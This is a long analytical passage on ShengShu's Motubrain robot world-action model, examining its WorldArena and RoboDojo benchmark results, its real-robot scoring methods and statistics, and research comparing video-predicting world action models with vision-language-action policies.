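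In Motubrain's world-model mode, the planned movements determine the video, but this metric varies the instruction. If the movements stayed the same while the instruction changed, Motubrain should have produced nearly identical videos. The technical report doesn't describe how the team handled this.

Trajectory accuracy is better evidence that Motubrain responds to movements, since the arm in its videos follows the real path fairly closely. However, the test recordings show robots completing their tasks, and nobody has published a test of whether Motubrain correctly predicts what happens when a planned movement is wrong. This matters because Shang and colleagues found that two other world models, Ctrl-World and the action-controlled version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5, consistently showed policies succeeding more often than they did in the simulator. Shang and colleagues suggest that the models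 had learned too much from successful recordings.

### Better videos and better planning

Shang and colleagues found that EWMScore had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with usefulness as training data and only 0.360 with success in planning, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is none. They concluded that good video doesn't necessarily make a world model useful for a robot.

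The last two correlations come from just six models and two simple tasks, adjusting a bottle and ringing a bell. This table gives each model's EWMScore, calculated from the 16 values in the paper, and its average success rate on the two tasks:

| Model | EWMScore | Policy trained on its videos | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 54.9 | 58% | 20.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 54.5 | 28% | 16% |
| TesserAct | 53.2 | 18% | 18% |
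| RoboMaster | 51.8 | 37.5% | 14% |
| Vidar | 51.6 | 33% | 10.5% |
| Genie Envisioner | 43.6 | 14% | 15% |

These figures reproduce the published correlations of 0.600 and 0.360. With only six models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. Removing Genie Envisioner, which has by far the lowest video score but plans about as well as the others, raises that correlation from 0.36 to 0.84. The relationship between video score and planning may therefore be strong or weak, and is too uncertain for anyone to infer planning ability from EWMScore.

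The low success rates are stronger evidence of a gap. A π0.5 policy trained on real recordings succeeded in 77 per cent of attempts with the bottle and 66 per cent with the bell, while the best planner averaged about 20 per cent. Policies trained on generated data did better than the planners. The one trained on WoW's videos rang the bell in 71 per cent of attempts but adjusted the bottle in only 45 per cent.

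### The company's reply

In its technical report, the team acknowledges the correlation of 0.36 and argues that Motubrain "helps bridge this gap". The model ranked first for video on WorldArena and had the highest success rate in the team's comparison on RoboTwin 2.0. The team takes these results as a sign that what the model has learned is both visually accurate and useful for control.

The WorldArena and RoboTwin results come from separately trained versions of the model. For WorldArena, the team trained the model at high resolution on 2,500 recordings and used the planned movements to control the video. For RoboTwin, it trained the model on 27,500 recordings and prevented the actions from influencing the video. The versions share an architecture and probably much of their pretraining, so the results show that one design can do well at both video prediction and robot control, but not that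 the version with the best videos can also control a robot well.

One model's results can't establish a correlation between video prediction and robot control. A team with a strong video generator, plenty of data and enough computing power may do well on both WorldArena and RoboTwin even if better video prediction doesn't cause better control. To test the connection, ShengShu could measure both abilities in many models, or in successive versions of Motubrain as training improves its videos. It could also enter Motubrain in WorldArena's planning test, which would test this more directly than a RoboTwin score.

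### Jun Zhu and the scoring of entries

Both versions of WorldArena list a Jun Zhu of Tsinghua University as an author. ShengShu's founder, who also advised the Motubrain project, has the same name and works in the same field at the same university. They are very probably the same person, although the benchmark papers give only the university as his affiliation and don't mention ShengShu. The technical report's account of the WorldArena result doesn't mention the connection.

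This is a potential conflict of interest, but there is no sign that it affected the score. Software calculates all 16 metrics. Vidar, which Zhu also co-wrote, came only 14th on the leaderboard with 51.92. Overlap between organisers and entrants is also not unique to ShengShu. Amap, a Chinese mapping company, helped organise a competition based on the benchmark and supplied a baseline model for it, according to BestHub's *CVPR 2026 WorldArena Challenge Launches with Amap’s Open‑Source High‑Performance World Model Baseline*.

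A bigger limitation is that developers generate the test videos themselves and submit the files. In one entry for the second version, *xiaobo*, sxx1012 lists a closed model controlled by actions and promises an archive of all the test videos. When a model is closed, the organisers can't easily check how the developer made the videos, for example whether they generated several for each test and chose the best.

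Motubrain may have been trained on some of the videos used to test it. The benchmark's code repository, tsinghua-fib-lab's *WorldArena* (2026), reserves 10 of the 50 recordings for each task for testing and leaves 40 for training. The Motubrain Team trained on all 2,500 recordings, including the 500 original test videos. Since 6 March 2026, entrants have had to use a new test set. The repository's overview doesn't specify where this set comes from, so it may overlap with the old recordings. If it doesn't, training on all of them was legitimate.

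### What WorldArena 2.0 changed

The benchmark's developers published a second version in May 2026 and later revised it. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 16 video metrics but adds touch, reinforcement learning inside world models, and tests beyond RoboTwin. The new tests include the LIBERO simulator and a real two-armed robot from AgileX. The published results cover Vidar but not Motubrain.

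The touch tests also show a gap between prediction and control. Genie Envisioner's predicted touch images were closer to the real ones than Vidar's on one of two similarity measures (0.456 against 0.278). But Vidar inserted an HDMI plug in 7 of 10 attempts, while Genie Envisioner failed every time. Jin and colleagues argue that the timing of contact matters more for such tasks than the average accuracy of the image.

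Reinforcement learning gave more encouraging results. The researchers let a π0.5 policy practise inside seven different world models and then tested it in the simulator:

| Where the policy practised | Ring bell | Adjust bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (imitation learning only) | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| In WoVR, a world model | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| In Ctrl-World, a world model | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| In the simulator itself | 87.3% | 78.9% |

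The two world models in the table gave the best results, and training a policy in either one produced much of the improvement that training in the simulator did. The figures are somewhat too high because the researchers trained each policy only once and reported its best result during training.

In another experiment, a system that turns predictions into movements received real future images instead of predicted ones. It adjusted the bottle in 66 per cent of attempts, compared with 32 per cent without future images and 33 per cent with the images in the wrong order. Accurate predictions can clearly help, but the images have to be in the right order.

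Used as planners on the real robot, the six world models succeeded in 0 to 30 per cent of attempts at pouring water and 0 to 50 per cent at wiping a table, with ten attempts each. Success in RoboTwin correlated with success on the real robot at 0.348, but the sample was again too small to rule out chance.

### The ranking since April

By June 2026, other models had reportedly scored higher than Motubrain's 63.77. The competition at the CVPR conference had a video quality track with the same six groups of metrics. BestHub, a site that republishes Chinese technology articles, reported on 29 May that ZhiYuan's GE 2.0 had won the WorldArena championship. On 5 June it reported that Boundless, a model from Tongji University in Shanghai, had scored 67.87 and placed second overall. Boundless also had the best score for an open-source model, 64.54. Both Boundless scores beat Motubrain's if the competition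 used the same test set as the April leaderboard.

The competition's second track measures how much a world model's generated data improves a robot policy. In early June, WoW, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, temporarily ranked first on this track, according to ETown Times' *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026). That version was the smallest in the WoW series, with 1.3 billion parameters. WoW had also produced the most useful training data in Shang and colleagues' original tests, but it ranked only 11th for video quality on the April leaderboard, more than nine points behind Motubrain.

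The ranking may have changed since the June reports, because WorldArena runs a live leaderboard and scheduled later updates for 15 and 25 June. Researchers have also adapted the benchmark to other recordings, but the resulting scores aren't comparable with the original benchmark's. In November, for example, *AuroraWorld* (2026) reported 64.6 for a model that predicts the view from a robot's own camera. That score averages only 14 of the 16 metrics and comes from DROID, a different collection of robot recordings, so it doesn't show that the model outperforms Motubrain.

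## Tests on real robots and unfamiliar tasks

The Motubrain Team scored 22 attempts on real robots for its April technical report, *Motubrain*. The robot served oden (a Japanese stew) with a drink, mixed cocktails and arranged flowers. For each task, the team first trained the model on 100 recordings of complete, successful runs, without labels for the individual steps.

| Task | Steps | Average time | Attempts | Score out of 100 |
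|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving oden | 7 | 33 seconds | 5 | 98.54 |
| Mixing a cocktail | 15 | 124 seconds | 7 | 97.34 |
| Arranging flowers | 10 | 138 seconds | 10 | 83.30 |

In the oden task, the right hand pours a drink while the left hand scoops dumplings from a pot into a bowl. The cocktail task has the longest sequence of steps, from filling a mixing glass to squeezing syrup into the finished drink. In the flower task, the robot puts three branches into a vase, sprays them with water and moves the vase to the table. The team counted consecutive attempts, so it didn't pick the best ones within a series.

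### Why the score isn't a success rate

Every step of a task is worth the same share of the 100 points. The robot gets full credit for a step if it succeeds at the first try, 80 per cent after one retry, 50 per cent after two, and nothing after three or more. With $n$ attempts, $m$ steps and $c_{ij}$ for the credit in attempt $i$ at step $j$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} \in \{1,\; 0.8,\; 0.5,\; 0\}.$$

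A robot that misses one of the ten flower steps in every attempt would score 90 without ever finishing the task, while one that needs two retries for every step would always finish but score only 50.

The two measures can differ widely. Chen and colleagues published both for RoboDojo's tests on real robots. π0.5 scored 28 points for filling a pen holder but didn't complete the task in any of ten attempts. It scored 72 points for standing bottles upright and succeeded half the time.

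The Motubrain Team published scores for individual steps but no success rates for its three tasks. In the oden task, the robot lost points only for pouring, and the loss is consistent with one pour that took two retries. The robot therefore completed all five attempts.

In the cocktail task, Motubrain lost points on four steps, mainly when filling the mixing glass and putting the drink on the tray. Its scores imply that it completed every step within two retries in at least five of the seven attempts, and that at least two attempts involved a retry.

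The flower score is much harder to interpret. These are the points for the three branches, out of 10 for each step:

| Branch | Picking it up | Putting it in the vase |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Second | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Third | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The robot could have scored 83.30 by completing every step in all ten attempts, with many retries. It could also have got the same score if every attempt included a step that earned no credit: picking up the third branch in four attempts, inserting it in four others, and picking up the second branch in the remaining two.

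The small number of attempts adds further uncertainty. If a step fails with probability $p$, the chance that it succeeds in all $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record can't rule out at the usual level of confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a robot completes five attempts without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The limit falls to 35 per cent with seven attempts and 26 per cent with ten. In the oden test, the left hand picked up the dumplings every time, but that alone doesn't rule out a failure rate of almost one in two. The team would need 59 attempts without a failure to bring the limit down to 5 per cent.

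### Trying again after a failure

The flower task best shows how Motubrain handles its own mistakes. The robot scored so low on picking up the third branch that it must have needed retries or failed altogether in at least six of the ten attempts. It did much better with the water spray and with moving the vase, scoring 9.5 to 10 points per step.

The team doesn't explain why the robot did worse with each successive branch. A vase that already holds two branches has less room for a third, but the robot also had more trouble picking up the later branches. The last branch may have been harder to reach or see.

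The robot tried again when a flower missed the vase, although none of the training recordings showed a retry after a failed step. It had received its instruction only once, at the start. The team concludes that the model has learned the goal of the whole task and isn't replaying a fixed movement.

The robot reacted to what its cameras recorded, so it was not blindly replaying movements. But its behaviour has a simpler explanation than an understanding of the aim. After a missed insertion, the hand is often still holding the branch near the opening, which looks much like the moment before the first try. A model that has learned what to do in that situation will do it again.

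A harder test would use failures that leave the scene in a state not found in the recordings, such as a branch on the floor or a vase on its side. The team published no results for such cases.

### A new robot, new flowers and a helping hand

The team says a new type of robot requires 50 to 100 recordings, and all three scored tasks used the upper end of that range. The team gives no scores for 50 recordings, so the effect of halving the data is unknown. It also doesn't give separate results for each of its humanoids.

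The recordings also had to show the task itself, so a customer with one robot and five tasks might need 500 recordings. If a human operator works at about the speed of the finished model, 100 recordings of the flower task take just under four hours, not counting the time to put the flowers back. That is a modest effort for one task, but the robot still has to be trained skill by skill, which ShengShu's press release had promised would no longer be necessary.

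In another experiment, the team trained the model with one type of flower and one vase in a single room, then moved the robot to an unfamiliar home. The team reports a success rate above 80 per cent there with four new combinations of flowers and vases. The task stayed the same, so the experiment tests how well a learned skill carries over to new objects and surroundings.

The team doesn't report the number of attempts, so readers can't judge how precise the figure is. If the robot had tried each combination five times and succeeded in 17 of the 20 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent.

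The technical report compares this result with a vision-language-action (VLA) baseline, which typically needs training on at least three kinds of object before it can handle a fourth. It also claims a "significantly higher success rate" than VLAs on the flower task. It doesn't name the baseline or give its success rate, and the tables for the real-robot tests include only Motubrain. Thousands of attempts in simulation support Motubrain's advantage over VLAs, but there is no published evidence that readers can check for real robots.

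The oden task also showed that the two arms can work independently. When a person filled the glass before the robot had finished pouring, the other arm kept scooping dumplings. This wasn't guaranteed, because Motubrain predicts both arms' movements together in one chunk, and a model trained on recordings of simultaneous pouring and scooping might learn that one always accompanies the other. The team doesn't say how often it tried the interruption, and it didn't test whether one arm would wait when the other was late.

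The robots also tidied a sofa and a bathroom sink, putting clothes in a laundry basket and a toothbrush in its cup. The team presents these two tasks as demonstrations, without scores.

### Is anyone using it commercially?

ShengShu claimed that robotics companies were already using Motubrain in their training programmes. Even if true, this would be development work, not the use of robots to earn money for a customer.

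The company also mentioned industrial and commercial settings. The technical report's list of future work includes tasks in which the robot moves around, richer use of touch, and busier surroundings with people. Many factories and shops would need at least one of these.

Astribot, one of ShengShu's three named partners, later launched its own world action model, Lumo-2, on 15 July, according to *星尘智能发布业界首个家庭隐式世界动作模型Lumo-2* (王, 2026). Lumo-2 predicts the future in a compressed form instead of generating video. Astribot showed it doing 22 household jobs, including frying an egg, ironing and mixing cocktails.

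王 says Astribot's strategy is to develop the model, the robot's operating system and the robot together, and doesn't mention Motubrain. The two companies may still be working together, since ShengShu used Astribot's S1 robots for much of its testing in the autumn. But that testing doesn't show that Astribot, or any of its customers, uses ShengShu's model.

ShengShu's team sounded more cautious in October, when it began the public training of Motubrain 2.0. It said that research on AI for the physical world was still exploratory and that the results had yet to be tested, according to TMTPost.

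### Thousands of trials for Motubrain 2.0

That public training included 5,624 real-robot trials, about 250 times as many as the team had scored in April. Each of the 19 saved versions went through roughly 296 trials, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way for a version that succeeds half the time. This was precise enough to show that the drop from 62 to 45 per cent with the wrong sampling weights was not due to chance.

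The total is weaker evidence about the finished model because most of the trials tested versions that the team later trained further. Their results can't be combined into one success rate. If the team spread each version's trials over ten tasks, each task would also have only about 30 trials and a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

The team wants people to remember Motubrain 2.0 for its *zero-shot* ability, meaning that a robot can attempt a task without training for it. At release, this is limited to the S1 and the PiPER arm. Leiphone points out that companies use the term loosely. Attempting a task without any training on it is harder than handling new objects in a practised task, even if the success rates are the same. The April test used unfamiliar vases in a task the model had already practised, so it was the easier kind.

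The average of 73.4 per cent that the model reached on four real tasks with the help of human video was a zero-shot result. Other figures show what a few recordings can add. ITBear科技资讯 gives these results for real robots:

| Task | Recordings of the task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting chopsticks | 1 | 70% |
| Opening a bottle and pouring water | 30 | 92.5% |
| Sorting objects on a moving conveyor belt | 50 | 98.3% |

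The team also used real-time chunking for the conveyor belt. All three tasks needed fewer recordings than the 100 per task the team used in April. But no task appears in both sets of tests, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction comes from the model rather than the choice of tasks.

In another method, called ICL-WAM, the robot receives a video of someone doing a task and then attempts it, without any change to the model's weights. Language models can similarly pick up a new task from examples in their instructions. On seven RoboTwin tasks it hadn't been trained on, the model succeeded in 69.52 per cent of attempts. On six real tasks, its average score was 83.5, which again isn't a success rate.

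Motubrain had some of its weakest results in the team's own comparison of the model with and without Motubrain-Harness, software that adds a language model as planner. On four household tasks, using instructions it knew from training, Motubrain 2.0 alone succeeded in 22 per cent of 32 trials. With the planner, it succeeded in 91 per cent. On six tabletop tasks, the planner raised the success rate from 15 to 67 per cent.

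Much of that gain depended on 15 ready-made skills in the software. When the team removed them, the rate on the tabletop tasks fell back to 21 per cent.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the April report, which stressed that Motubrain worked without a separate planner. The tasks are different and may be harder, and in April the model had trained on 100 recordings of each task. Still, 22 per cent on household tasks with familiar instructions is far below 73.4 per cent on the team's four zero-shot tasks, so the results can depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

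The developers now describe the model's role more modestly too. Zeyuan Wang, a core contributor, compared it to a person's muscle memory. Hengkai Tan, who led the April project, talked about shifting the intelligence to the language model.

The longest test ran for 20 days on 13 Astribot S1 robots, which made 3,137 attempts at household tasks. The team revised the planning software five times but did not change the weights of Motubrain 2.0. The success rate rose from 44 to 63 per cent overall, and from 13 to 57 per cent on tasks that involve moving around.

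With that many attempts, the overall gain is too large to be due to chance, provided that the mix of tasks stayed the same. But the average attempt took 487 seconds at the end, up from 144 at the start, and the language model processed almost eight times as much text and image data. The robots are still too slow for household use, and they fail more than a third of the time, so this remains a research system.

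### What RoboDojo tests

ShengShu chose most of the tasks described so far and scored the results itself. RoboDojo comes from outside the company and has two tracks, one in simulation and one on real robots. Motubrain 2.0's published scores come from the simulation track, the only one that divides its tasks into the five parts Leiphone refers to.

The simulated robot has two arms, and a model makes 50 attempts at each of 42 tasks. Chen and colleagues gave these results for 30 models in July, along with scores for human experts who steered the same simulated robot with virtual-reality equipment:

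| Part | Tasks | What it tests | Best model in July | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects | 14.12 | 90.05 |
| Precision | 8 | Fine work, such as putting tubes into narrow holes | 18.32 | 68.06 |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Many dependent steps | 25.74 | 83.63 |
| Memory | 6 | Using something that is no longer in view | 13.37 | 75.25 |
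| Open | 8 | Instructions for tasks absent from the training data | 1.98 | 85.13 |

The scores include partial credit for progress, and the benchmark also measures how often a model completes the whole task. The best model overall in July scored 13.07 and completed the whole task in 8.80 per cent of its attempts.

RoboDojo is much harder than RoboTwin 2.0 partly because it supplies little training data. It provides 100 recordings for each of 34 tasks, almost all from tidy scenes, plus 100 simple recordings with varied backgrounds and clutter. In July, π0.5 scored 20.92 on the generalisation tasks in standard scenes and 5.82 in randomised ones. Motubrain's near-perfect results on RoboTwin came after training on 25,000 randomised recordings, far more than RoboDojo provides.

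The open tasks have no training recordings. They call for skills that appear elsewhere in the data, but in a new combination or for a new goal. In one, the robot has to pick up whatever the instruction names, after practising grasping in many other tasks. The open tasks are the most relevant part of the benchmark for a model meant to serve as a general robot brain.

### 49.95 without open tasks, 41.28 with them

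Motubrain 2.0 averaged 49.95 on the four parts with training data, which put it in first place on that measure. The overall leader in July had averaged about 16 on the same four parts. With the open tasks included, Motubrain 2.0 scored 41.28, and Leiphone compares this with three general-purpose models:

| Model | Score over all five parts |
|---|---|
| Motubrain 2.0 | 41.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39.40 |
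| GPT-6 Astra | 28.97 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.60 |

RoboDojo gives each of the five parts equal weight, whatever its number of tasks. If 49.95 is calculated in the same way, the score on the open tasks follows from the two averages:

$$5 \times 41.28 - 4 \times 49.95 = 206.40 - 199.80 = 6.6.$$

This is more than three times the best open score from July, but still very low. Motubrain 2.0 reached 63 per cent of the human experts' average on the four parts with training data, but only 8 per cent on the open tasks. A full test includes 400 attempts at the eight open tasks. If every point came from a completed task, the robot would have succeeded in about 26 of them.

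The training data contain the movement skills that the open tasks require, so a lack of skills can't be the whole reason. The model seems unable to connect those skills with instructions it wasn't trained on. Post-training may be partly responsible. If ShengShu trained the model on RoboDojo's recordings, as entrants normally do, those 34 tasks and about 20 hours of data may have narrowed its responses to instructions. This would also help explain why the same model did far better on the team's own zero-shot tests.

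Motubrain 2.0's ranking above Claude Opus 5.5 also needs careful interpretation, because the lead is less than two points and Claude is a general-purpose model that was not built to move robot arms. *Embodied Turing Machines* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of using such models for control. The model either chooses the robot's movements itself, through repeated calls during the task, or directs a VLA that carries them out.

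Hu and colleagues removed the model from the robot altogether. Beforehand, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ordinary programs that find the objects in the camera images and calculate the movements. These programs completed 70.24 per cent of attempts across the 42 tasks.

That figure is a success rate, while Motubrain 2.0's 41.28 includes credit for unfinished tasks. Motubrain 2.0's success rate is therefore probably below 41 per cent, and the programs are ahead by about 29 points or more. The programs use the exact camera data, object shapes and table height that come with the benchmark, which a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen wouldn't have. Each task, including the open ones, also needs some code of its own. Hu and colleagues name generalisation as the main weakness of their method.

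Under RoboDojo's July rules, developers must release their trained weights and code and pass a check on hidden layouts to get a verified place on the leaderboard. RoboDojo lists other results separately. Motubrain 2.0's weights were still private in late November, so it couldn't meet the first condition. Closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 can't meet it either.

The real-robot track would test ShengShu's claims more directly. It has 18 tasks on three types of two-armed robot, one of them based on the PiPER arm that Motubrain 2.0 supports. The organisers restore the same starting layout before every attempt, and three people score each recording without knowing which model they are watching. No company takes part in the official evaluation.

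Models receive 100 recordings per task for this track, the same number Motubrain had for its cocktail and flower tasks. The best of the ten models tested by July, π0.5, completed 12.8 per cent of its attempts, while human operators completed all of theirs.

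## Whether learning to predict video improves robot control

Motubrain's developers expect a model that learns to predict video to control robots better than one that learns only to act. Their premise combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Starting from a network trained on ordinary video helps.
- Predicting video during training on robot recordings helps.
- Generating future video while the robot is working helps.

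Motubrain uses video prediction in three ways. It starts from the video model Vidu, keeps a video loss throughout training, and denoises the future video for a few steps before it finalizes an action. A typical VLA does none of these, so comparing it with Motubrain tests all three together. In 2026, several groups tried to separate their effects.

### DreamZero against two VLAs

NVIDIA produced some of the strongest evidence for WAMs on real robots. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) presented DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's video generator Wan 2.1. NVIDIA trained it on about 500 hours of recordings from 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. The recordings averaged 4.4 minutes and about 42 subtasks each, whereas most robot datasets repeat a few tasks many times.

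The researchers trained two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, on the same recordings, with the same batch size and number of steps. One version of each VLA started from a vision-language model with no robot experience. The other started from the released weights, which already contained thousands of hours of robot training. All the tests took place in unfamiliar rooms with unfamiliar objects. The scores are the average share of a task that the robot completed over 80 attempts:

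| Model | Ten tasks from the recordings | Ten new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| VLAs with earlier robot training | 27.4% at best | 16.3% |
| VLAs without it | Near 0% | Below 1% |

The new tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it, whatever the instruction.

The results were closer on a one-armed Franka robot with public training data. In 40 attempts each at new tasks, DreamZero fully completed nine (22.5 per cent), GR00T five (12.5 per cent) and π0.5 three (7.5 per cent). These differences could be due to chance.

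Because all the models trained on the same recordings, the amount of new robot data can't explain DreamZero's lead, but the model's size might. DreamZero has several times as many parameters as either VLA, so the same number of training steps took far more computation, and Ye and colleagues found that larger video models controlled the robot better. DreamZero also differs from the VLAs on all three claims at once.

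In another of their experiments, 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot, with no recorded actions, improved DreamZero's score on new tasks by more than 42 per cent in relative terms. An ordinary VLA can't easily match this because it needs recorded actions.

### Starting from a video generator

The best evidence for video pretraining is that it seems to replace some robot data. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better Than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested published models on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instructions, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout in the LIBERO simulator's one-armed tasks. Cosmos-Policy, a WAM with no general robot training before it learned the LIBERO tasks, succeeded in 82.2 per cent of attempts. X-VLA, a VLA first trained on 288,000 robot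 trajectories, succeeded in 71.4 per cent. But π0.5, a VLA trained on a broader mixture of robot and web data, reached 85.7 per cent.

*OpenWAM* compares WAMs of the same kind built on four video generators, which range from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters. Success rates on RoboTwin 2.0 rose with generator size, although the 14-billion-parameter model scored only 1.4 percentage points higher than the 5-billion one. The generators also differ in training data and design, so size may not be the only cause.

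Other results suggest that the starting model doesn't have to be a video generator. ImageWAM, which starts from an image-editing model and predicts one future picture, scored 83.1 per cent on LIBERO-Plus without robot pretraining. Fast-WAM, which starts from the video generator Wan 2.2, scored 51.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues at Robbyant accept that web video is valuable but object to starting from a generator made for films and clips. They argue that such a generator compresses images to preserve appearance and learns to use later frames when generating earlier ones, which a working robot can't do. Adapting it with scarce robot data may then erase some of what it learned. They instead trained LingBot-VA 2.0 from scratch on web images and video. Their objection also applies to Motubrain's use of Vidu.

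None of these comparisons changes only the starting weights. That would require comparing identical networks that start with weights learned from video, weights learned from captioned pictures, and random weights.

### Predicting video during robot training

The cleanest test of the video loss comes from Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*. They built four versions of a 6-billion-parameter model from Wan 2.2 and a new action stream, with the same training data and number of steps for each. On RoboTwin, this was the mixture of 27,500 recordings that the Motubrain Team also used. These are the average success rates:

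| Video loss in training | Future video at run time | RoboTwin 2.0 | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Yes | Together with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Yes | Before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No | None | 83.8% | 93.5% |

The first and last rows differ only in the video loss. Removing it lowered scores by 8 percentage points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. The drop was much larger on some tasks, such as arranging blocks by size, where the success rate in clean scenes fell from 94 to 56 per cent. On a real robot folding towels, the version without the video loss succeeded only 10 per cent of the time, far less than the other versions. Hugging Face has since rerun the released LIBERO model and, according to its documentation, measured a success rate of 96.4 per cent over 2,000 attempts, close to the published figure.

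The version without the video loss still started from Wan's weights, so the experiment measures what the loss adds to video pretraining. The loss may help partly by preserving what Wan learned, because a network that has to keep predicting video can't easily overwrite it.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, got a less favourable result. They trained versions of another model under matched settings, first to imitate actions alone and then with up to three more objectives: generating video, predicting the video that follows from given actions, and inferring actions from video. On RoboCasa-GR1, a simulated humanoid benchmark with familiar conditions, imitation alone did best. On LIBERO-Plus, the video objective helped:

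| Training objectives | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 77.96% |
| Actions and video generation | 81.22% |
| All four from the start | 77.18% |
| Actions and video generation, with the other two added in the last fifth of training | 83.15% |

Video generation helped mostly when the camera position changed, raising success by 13.32 points. It didn't help when the robot's starting pose or the layout changed. On real recordings from the DROID collection, the video objective reduced the average error in predicted actions by about 5 per cent, but this test didn't involve a moving robot.

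The two studies disagree about familiar conditions. The video loss clearly helped Fast-WAM on RoboTwin, where the test scenes resemble the training scenes. A likely reason is that Fast-WAM had a large pretrained video generator, which the video loss could help preserve, while Tang and colleagues tested the objectives in a framework that predicts features from image-recognition models. They warn that their moderate-scale results may not hold for larger models and datasets.

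Performance also depends on what the network predicts. *Change WAM* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) added tokens that predict changes in the image, the depth and the robot's position, and also changed how the two streams exchange information. Together, these changes raised an existing WAM's success rate by 11.13 points on LIBERO-Plus, and by 18.76 points on randomised RoboTwin scenes when the model had trained only on clean ones.

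*RAP-WAM* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a smaller image error doesn't necessarily mean more accurate actions. This would fit the weak correlation between video scores and planning in WorldArena's tests. The paper reports that a WAM's average success rate on RoboDojo rose from 22.80 to 27.55 per cent when it was trained on its own imperfect predictions, with more weight given to the parts of the video that respond to actions.

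### Generating video while the robot works

Fast-WAM's average scores suggest that generating future video is unnecessary at run time. The version that generates none did as well as the other two on RoboTwin and scored less than one point below the better of them on LIBERO. It took 190 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 810 for the version that generates the video first.

The two versions tied overall, but their scores on individual tasks showed large differences in both directions. The version that generates video and actions together did very badly on three tasks. It opened the microwave in only 3 per cent of clean attempts, against 62 per cent for the version without future video, and was also far behind at pressing a stapler and putting a can in a basket. On the other 47 tasks, it was ahead by an average of 1.4 points in clean scenes and 1.1 in randomised ones, though this proves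 little because the three worst tasks were picked out after the results were known.

Motus had also done slightly better on RoboTwin when it generated video alongside the actions, but its single trained network may have had less training in working without a future image.

The difference is larger in unfamiliar conditions. Tang and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In each pair, the action tokens could draw on the generated future in one model but not in the other. Access to the generated future raised success by 16.14 and 14.93 points on LIBERO-Plus but lowered success by 2.33 and 4.00 points on RoboCasa-GR1.

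The researchers then altered the video during denoising to see what the models took from it. Mixing in noise at up to half strength changed the predicted actions by less than 1 per cent and had no substantial effect on success. Swapping the order of the two future segments cut success on LIBERO-Plus by 24 to 32 points. For a robot arranging flowers, a blurred prediction would be good enough as long as it showed the hand reaching the vase before opening. The models hadn't trained on video with swapped segments, so although the drop shows that they use the order of events, it doesn't measure how well they would do without video.

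Developers disagree about whether a robot needs to generate future images at run time. *GlanceWAM* (2026) argues that robots succeed less often without them, and generates them in the background so that the robot doesn't have to wait. Change WAM made its gains in unfamiliar conditions without generating any video at run time.

Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video, which the robot then followed faithfully. The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* covers a survey that warns that a confident wrong prediction can start a long chain of actions that is hard to stop. According to the survey, the same ability to predict could be used to check a movement before the robot makes it.

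### The case for VLAs

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that VLAs have the advantage in knowledge of objects and words. A VLA can move a can of Coke to a picture of Taylor Swift, for example, because it recognises her from its web training. But they argue that the same VLA fails to untie a shoelace if its robot data contain nothing similar.

VLAs also need less computing power. On the same hardware, Zhang and colleagues at Huawei measured 63 milliseconds per prediction for the VLA π0.5, 300 for the fastest WAM and 1,175 for Motus. Developers have narrowed this gap considerably with Fast-WAM and Motubrain, though partly by generating less video.

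The Huawei group's main finding was that WAMs are robust to changes in their surroundings. It built a two-armed counterpart to LIBERO-Plus, called RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, for the comparison. The last column of this table divides each model's score under changed conditions by its original score:

| Benchmark | Model | Original | With changes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | LingBot-VA (WAM) | 92.1% | 74.2% | 81% |
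| | Motus (WAM with a vision-language model) | 87.0% | 71.5% | 82% |
| | π0.5 (VLA) | 78.4% | 58.6% | 75% |
| | X-VLA (VLA) | 65.6% | 53.1% | 81% |
| LIBERO | π0.5 (VLA) | 96.9% | 85.7% | 88% |
| | GE-Act (WAM) | 94.4% | 80.3% | 85% |
| | Cosmos-Policy (WAM) | 98.5% | 82.2% | 83% |

LingBot-VA already scored higher than X-VLA on RoboTwin before the test conditions changed, and both kept 81 per cent of their original scores afterwards. On LIBERO, π0.5 lost the least. The figures therefore don't show that WAMs as a group cope better with change. On RoboTwin, the WAMs had particular trouble when the camera was moved. LingBot-VA's success rate fell to 28.9 per cent and Motus's to 21.6 per cent, while π0.5's was 45.6 per cent.

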